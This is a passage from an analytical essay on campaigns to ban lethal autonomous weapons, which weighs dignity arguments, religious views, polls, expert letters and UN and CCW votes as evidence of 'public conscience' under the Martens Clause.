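The other published reply, Bo's (2025) *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, questions whether humans and autonomous weapons should be set against each other. Bo argues that armed forces mostly use people and AI together, so the behaviour of the combination is what matters. Heller agrees that people tend to trust machines too much, but notes that they also ignore good advice from them. He says we want humans in the loop only if we cannot trust the weapon.

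Heller's list of human failings leaves out another worry about machines that feel nothing. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, begin with the German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot tormented by guilt over his small part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared a world in which people contribute to terrible acts "like screws in a machine", without knowing it. Hatred causes atrocities, but so does treating killing as an administrative routine, and removing emotion from the battlefield would not obviously help with that.

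### Dignity and the freedom to hold fire

Human Rights Watch's best-known statement of the dignity argument comes from Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. He said that if machines decide when to use force, people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

Heller's main objection is that much of modern war already involves killing people without considering them as individuals. The people under a B-52 are faceless to its crew. Most American drone strikes, by his account, have targeted groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern. If dignity requires the killer to consider each victim as an individual, the principles of humanity also forbid most artillery, and no state accepts that. He also doubts that victims mind whether a human or a machine kills them. Someone hit by a shell cannot tell whether a human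 or a computer aimed it, and a person might prefer a quick death from an accurate machine to bleeding out from a bullet that a human aimed badly.

The point about victims' preferences is weaker than it looks, because people can be wronged without knowing it. The comparison with artillery is a stronger objection, because it suggests that Human Rights Watch must either condemn many other weapons too or explain how a gunner's remote decision is relevantly different from a programmer's.

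Others doubt that dignity is precise enough to support the argument. An essay in Defense One (2015) observes that people agree little on what dignity means, that plenty of undignified conduct is legal, and that we sometimes trade dignity for security, as when airport staff search us. *Non Conscious on Conscious Violence* examines the most prominent arguments more carefully and finds that none of them establishes that being killed by a non-conscious thing necessarily violates dignity. On this view, the real dispute is about how we ought to express respect for conscious life. A society could decide that leaving killing to machines expresses contempt, much as societies have rules about how to treat the dead. The objection would then be real, but it would rest on a shared attitude, so Human Rights Watch would again be relying on public conscience.

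Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, offer a more specific reason. They accept for the sake of argument that AI-controlled weapons may be more precise than soldiers and better at following the law, but they object that such weapons would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized". The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not require them to, so soldiers are free to show restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom as fundamental both to human dignity and to humanity in warfare.

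This argument improves on the argument from compassion because it does not depend on how often soldiers are merciful, so the poor evidence about resistance to killing does not weaken it. It also fits Anzio better, where the soldiers were free to choose regardless of whether their sergeant was right.

International law may leave a soldier free to hold fire, but his commander can order him to shoot, and his own country can punish him if he refuses. A commander could also set a machine stricter limits than the law does, such as never firing on soldiers who are running away. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that a rule fixed in advance cannot replace a person who sees a particular enemy and relents. That seems right, but it applies mainly to fighting at close range. They find some legal support for requiring human control in the general principles of humanitarian law, and more in human rights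 law.

### The campaign's moral language

The campaign often gives ethics priority over law. Steve Goose, then director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, said in 2018 that ethical concerns "trump all". Stop Killer Robots says on its website that autonomous weapons "dehumanise us", reducing people to data points.

Rosert and Sauer (2019), who both support a ban, argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the campaign still did not go far enough. They said campaigners had carried over a message from their successes against landmines and cluster munitions, which was that the weapon cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. For autonomous weapons, that message could become outdated if engineers solve the problem. It also implies that using the weapons against soldiers is acceptable, and it could lead governments to settle for restrictions, such as allowing the weapons only on the high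 seas, where there are few civilians. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* similarly concedes that the rule of distinction cannot require perfection from machines and might not lead to a categorical ban.

Rosert and Sauer therefore wanted dignity to come first. They did not see its vagueness as a problem, because proportionality and unnecessary suffering are also vague and yet are central to the law. They were less enthusiastic about the Martens Clause. They wrote that using it to bring morality into the law was "a worthwhile endeavor", but that the clause is itself controversial and that citing it draws campaigners back into a legal dispute when they could make the moral argument without it.

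This is persuasive as strategy, and it is a reason not to build a whole report on the clause. Better technology can't defeat the argument from dignity, but evidence can't strengthen it either, and Heller is right that people simply accept or reject its starting point.

Human Rights Watch has since given its dignity argument a firmer basis in human rights law. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which it published with the Harvard clinic in April 2025, it argued that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, as well as the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. Human rights law applies to policing as well as war, and its treaties expressly mention dignity. It therefore suits the argument better than the Martens Clause, which refers to "humanity" but not dignity. Rosert and Sauer, like Shany and Shereshevsky, had already made similar arguments.

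### Religious allies

The campaign's alliance with religious leaders began with one of its founding members, PAX, a Dutch peace organisation with Catholic and Protestant roots. In 2014 PAX organised an interfaith declaration calling for a ban. More than 160 religious leaders and faith-based organisations signed it, including Desmond Tutu, the former Anglican archbishop of Cape Town. The World Council of Churches, whose members are mostly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox, has also called for a ban.

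The Vatican acts separately and has a diplomatic standing that the others lack. The Holy See is a party to the CCW, and was already among the states seeking a ban when it made its 2018 statement there. In June 2024, Pope Francis urged the G7 leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons and told them that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". The Vatican's doctrinal and cultural offices repeated his appeal in January 2025 in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, warned in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026 that leaders were evading responsibility by handing decisions about life and death to machines.

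Much of this would fit in a Human Rights Watch report, because a reader needs no religious belief to agree with it. The interfaith declaration objects that a machine has no moral agency and cannot answer for killing an innocent person, and Francis wrote in his peace message for 2024 that such weapons can never be morally responsible subjects.

The campaign's religious allies use theology to explain why a human life has such worth. For the Vatican, people have dignity because God created them in his image. The declaration speaks of the sacredness of life. New Oxford Review's *‘Target’ or Man?*, a Catholic commentary, says that only persons can bear responsibility because they have a conscience and "stand before God". This gives believers an answer to the complaint that dignity is vague, but it cannot settle what the Martens Clause means, since the clause binds states of every religion and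 of none. It also doesn't quite explain why the programmer of an autonomous weapon fails to respect the image of God in the people it targets, if a bomber crew can respect it in people they never see.

Religious leaders do not all support a ban. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI that many evangelical leaders signed. The signatories held that AI in warfare might reduce loss of life and better protect civilians, and they judged the technology by love of neighbour and the just war tradition. They agreed with the Pope that nobody can delegate moral responsibility to a machine, but instead of calling for a ban they concluded only that lethal action involving AI must have human "oversight or review", which could include a review after the strike.

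## What counts as public conscience

Human Rights Watch's report *Heed the Call* defines the dictates of public conscience as shared moral guidelines that shape the actions of states and individuals. It does not equate public conscience with majority opinion. Following the philosopher Peter Asaro, who also gave feedback on the report, it describes conscience as "feeling compelled by, or believing in, a specific moral obligation or duty". By that standard, someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they might break down is not objecting on grounds of conscience.

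Human Rights Watch takes its method from Theodor Meron, who recommended consulting a range of opinions because governments and peoples can both hold immoral views. It therefore considers the opinions of governments and of the public, including both polls and expert views in the latter. It gives more weight to the experts, arguing that they have often thought about the subject at length, whereas poll answers depend on the question and "do not necessarily reflect moral consideration".

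This definition is sensible but strict, and most of the people who gathered the evidence asked about something broader.

### What the polls asked

Human Rights Watch cites four surveys in *Heed the Call*, and all of them found a majority on its side.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans, nationally representative | The "trend toward using" completely autonomous weapons | 55% opposed |
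| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | Developing and using lethal autonomous weapons systems | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people from 25 countries | Using autonomous weapons systems | 56% opposed |
| Belgian national survey, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | Whether Belgium should support efforts to ban the weapons | 60% agreed, 23% disagreed |

The wording differed each time but the results were similar, so the majority probably did not result from one badly phrased question. Carpenter, a political scientist, also tested the effect of wording by using both "robotic weapons" and "lethal robots" in her survey.

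Of the four surveys, the Open Roboethics survey is the only one for which Human Rights Watch reports people's reasons. Thirty-four percent of all respondents, or about three in five of the opponents, rejected the weapons because "humans should always be the one to make life/death decisions". Others worried that the weapons would be unreliable, would spread, or would leave nobody accountable. Engineers might one day fix unreliability, and the fear of proliferation is about consequences, so on Asaro's definition the survey found something like conscience in about a third of respondents. The true share may be higher, since a person who mentioned accountability could also have felt a moral duty. The survey averaged only about twenty people per country.

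Ipsos had a much larger sample, but before asking participants how they felt, it told them that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which may have prompted some to think in moral terms. Its results also varied widely between countries. Opposition was highest in Russia, at 69 percent. Support was 60 percent in India, 47 percent in China and 34 percent in the United States. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, so a poll that weighted countries by population might have found no majority against the weapons.

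Human Rights Watch reports that 73 percent of active-duty military personnel in Carpenter's survey opposed the weapons, and suggests that they understand war at first hand. This finding gets more attention than it deserves. Fewer than one in a hundred American adults is on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would contain only a handful of them. Unless the pollster questioned many more, the figure means very little.

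Attitudes also depend on what people are told about the circumstances. In a 2016 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons if other countries were developing them or if the weapons would protect American troops. A general question about a "trend" or "use" leaves respondents to imagine the circumstances. Their unease can still be sincere, but a prohibition has to hold even when an enemy has the same weapon, so a moral duty that gives way in that situation is a weak basis for one.

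### Letters and pledges

*Heed the Call* gives more space to evidence from experts than to polls, but by Asaro's definition some of that evidence is weaker evidence of public conscience. By June 2018 more than 3,500 scientists had signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers, which warned that autonomous weapons could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and that a military AI arms race would not benefit humanity. In 2017 the founders and chief executives of 116 AI and robotics companies wrote to the CCW about danger to civilians, an arms race and instability. More than 270 experts had endorsed a statement in 2013 that relied largely on the lack of scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately or judge proportionality. These arguments are mostly predictions. They may be right, and wanting to prevent a disaster is a moral aim, but a signatory who had only these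 reasons could consistently change sides if the predictions proved wrong.

Other statements are closer to conscience. In 2014 more than 20 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize called it "unconscionable" to develop machines that could kill without human intervention. In July 2018 AI researchers promised to have no part in making, selling or using such weapons, and more than 2,850 people had signed the pledge by the end of the month. They gave an explicitly moral reason, that machines should not take lives for which others, or nobody, would be to blame. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer, had refused to build such weapons in 2014, saying that it valued ethics over potential future revenue.

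A promise that may require a sacrifice from the person making it is better evidence that they feel a duty than a signature on an appeal to governments. But such promises don't always last. Google declared in June 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons, after more than 3,000 of its employees protested against its work for the US military's Project Maven. It dropped that commitment in February 2025.

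No letter can show how many experts declined to sign it. Many of the experts Human Rights Watch cites belonged to the campaign. ICRAC, which issued the 2013 statement, was one of the campaign's founders, and the Nobel Women's Initiative, which helped to organise the laureates' letter, sat on its steering committee. *Heed the Call* recommends that states express their opposition on Martens Clause grounds "in order further to develop the existing public conscience". Trying to persuade people is not improper, but if an organisation cites as evidence an opinion it helped to create, that evidence needs some independent confirmation.

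### Conscience as the outcome of a debate

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University and a founding member of ICRAC, distrusts both kinds of evidence. He argued on the ICRC's blog in 2017 that nobody has a reliable way to find out what most of the world's people think about anything. Answers change with the wording of the question, and few people know enough about these weapons for their answers to carry much moral weight. Opinion can also change quickly, which would leave the content of the law uncertain.

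He objects to experts because specialists in the ethics of new weapons tend to come from the powerful countries developing them, and are often close to the military. The objection hardly applies to the experts in *Heed the Call*, nearly all of whom oppose the weapons. But it does suggest that experts as a whole may be less opposed than that selection implies.

Sparrow distinguishes "the conscience of the public", which is only a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which is the conclusion of an open and inclusive debate at many levels of society. People who want to convince others have to give reasons that the others could accept, and he thinks this moves them away from self-interest and towards the common good. In his view, the conclusion deserves more confidence when the debate includes more perspectives. Expert opinion deserves some weight because experts deliberate, but wider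 publics have to test it. He has argued elsewhere that autonomous weapons would increase the risk of accidental war and violate the human rights of combatants, but he does not claim that the public conscience already forbids them, since one person's arguments contribute only a little to such a debate.

This account explains why a considered moral judgement might deserve legal weight when a poll result does not. It also makes the public conscience much harder to identify, because a debate, unlike a poll, may never end. Sparrow does not explain who would declare the debate concluded, or what the clause would require if people heard each other's reasons and still disagreed.

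### The record of governments

By the campaign's count, 26 states supported a preemptive ban in April 2018. They included Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, Pakistan and China, although China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, not their development or production. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and India were not on the list. Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 states that had called for a legally binding instrument of some kind. It included the members of the Non-Aligned Movement because the movement had made a joint statement.

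Some governments gave reasons that fit the definition of conscience well. In 2018 the African Group called letting machines decide who lives or dies "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". Ecuador said in 2013 that leaving such decisions to machines would contravene the public conscience. Even Russia warned that year of "serious implications for societal foundations, including the negating of human life". These statements are better evidence than a count of states, because they show that some governments objected on moral grounds and knew of the clause's language.

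Support for a treaty has grown since then. In September 2026 Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project, counted 130 states that had at some point expressed support for a binding instrument (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Seventy-six states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text that CCW experts had drafted, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

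The UN General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee and then in full session. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records that the committee approved the first resolution by 164 votes to 5. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and eight states abstained, including China, Iran and Israel. The committee's vote was 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025, according to its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The number in favour rose to 163 in 2026, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

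Changes of this size mean little, because they depend partly on which delegations turn up. In 2024, five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes when the resolution reached the full Assembly, bringing the total to 166 (*166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*). The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

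In its 2023 resolution, the General Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. The United States voted in favour, although it had opposed a ban in 2018. The campaign's announcement, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), overstates what the states voted for. The votes show that most governments want the UN to deal with the subject, but a government could vote yes without believing that the weapons are immoral.

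The CCW's review conference in November 2026 debated whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Two months earlier, nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though Løvold describes the expert group's report as heavily watered down. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the parties start negotiations. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The United States instead proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The parties eventually compromised on an instrument due by 2028, but left its legal status undecided, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more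 talks* (2026).

By Sparrow's standard, the Geneva talks are a poor example of public deliberation. The convention has 128 parties, but Automated Decision Research recorded statements from only 49 countries at the March 2026 session, some of them speaking for groups. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position, so support was weaker among them than among states in general. Much of the bargaining in November was private. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, so no argument made in the room could have changed Russia's position.

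The General Assembly is more inclusive than the Geneva talks, and its 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to all states. But its votes count states' positions, which Sparrow wants to distinguish from the public conscience. Self-interest also affects both sides. Russia and the United States want to be free to develop the weapons, while a state that could never build them gives up little by supporting a ban. The failure in Geneva is weak evidence against a public conscience, because any single government could block an agreement there. The majority for a treaty is real evidence of widespread concern, though it doesn't show how much of that concern is moral.

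### From human control to a total ban

Human Rights Watch gets from this record to premise 5 by pointing out that almost every CCW party that spoke in April 2018 stressed the need for human control over the use of force. It argues that requiring such control is "effectively equivalent" to banning weapons that lack it, and that the governments had therefore in effect condemned fully autonomous weapons.

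The argument is sound if everyone means the same thing by control. *Heed the Call* says that the term "remains to be defined", and the statements it quotes differ on what control requires. Pakistan described a growing sense that weapons with autonomous functions must remain under "direct control and supervision" by humans at all times. Greece wanted commanders and operators to remain "on the loop", as supervisors. The UN Secretary-General found agreement only that "human oversight" was necessary. A weapon that chose its own targets while an operator watched a screen might satisfy Greece and the Secretary-General but would probably not satisfy Pakistan. The United States also opposed a ban at the meeting where this consensus was supposedly emerging.

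Controlling the use of a weapon is also different from prohibiting the weapon itself. A state could accept that a human must control every attack and still develop and stockpile a system that can operate alone, with a switch to turn that mode off. China's position in 2018 shows that governments see the difference. Agreement on human control therefore cannot support a ban on development and production, even if it supports a ban on use.

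Human Rights Watch also rejected a compromise that would allow the weapons only where civilians are rare. It cited the dignity of combatants and the danger of proliferation, and argued that the requirement of humane treatment covers harm to civilian property, which might be present where civilians are not. It added that limited use would conflict with the "widespread public belief" that the weapons are morally wrong.

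The point about property is weak because the law already lets human soldiers damage civilian property in some attacks, and a machine could attack an unmanned vessel where nothing civilian is nearby, such as on the open sea. The appeal to public belief claims more than the polls show. *Heed the Call* reports questions about the weapons in general, none of which asked whether people would accept a machine that attacked only other machines. Many of the 34 percent who wanted humans to make life-and-death decisions might not have objected to such a machine, since no life would be at stake.

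The remaining argument, proliferation, is the best one for banning development as well as use. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or even build some autonomous weapons. If so, the danger that *Heed the Call* predicted is real, but a treaty among states would do less to prevent it than Human Rights Watch hoped. It may also be too late for a fully preemptive ban. ABC News reported activists' claims that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.

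The campaign's later aim, a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, fits the evidence about public conscience better than a total ban does. The dignity argument and the most clearly moral poll answers are about machines that select human beings as targets. States could prohibit those machines and set conditions for systems that attack missiles or empty vehicles. They would still have to decide how to treat attacks on crewed ships or tanks, where the machine aims at an object and kills the people inside.

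The UN Secretary-General also wants a treaty of this mixed kind. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that he urged the November conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Those words were still in the draft at about 2 a.m. on the last day. Russia reportedly objected to them, according to Løvold, and by 3:30 a.m. they had been removed.
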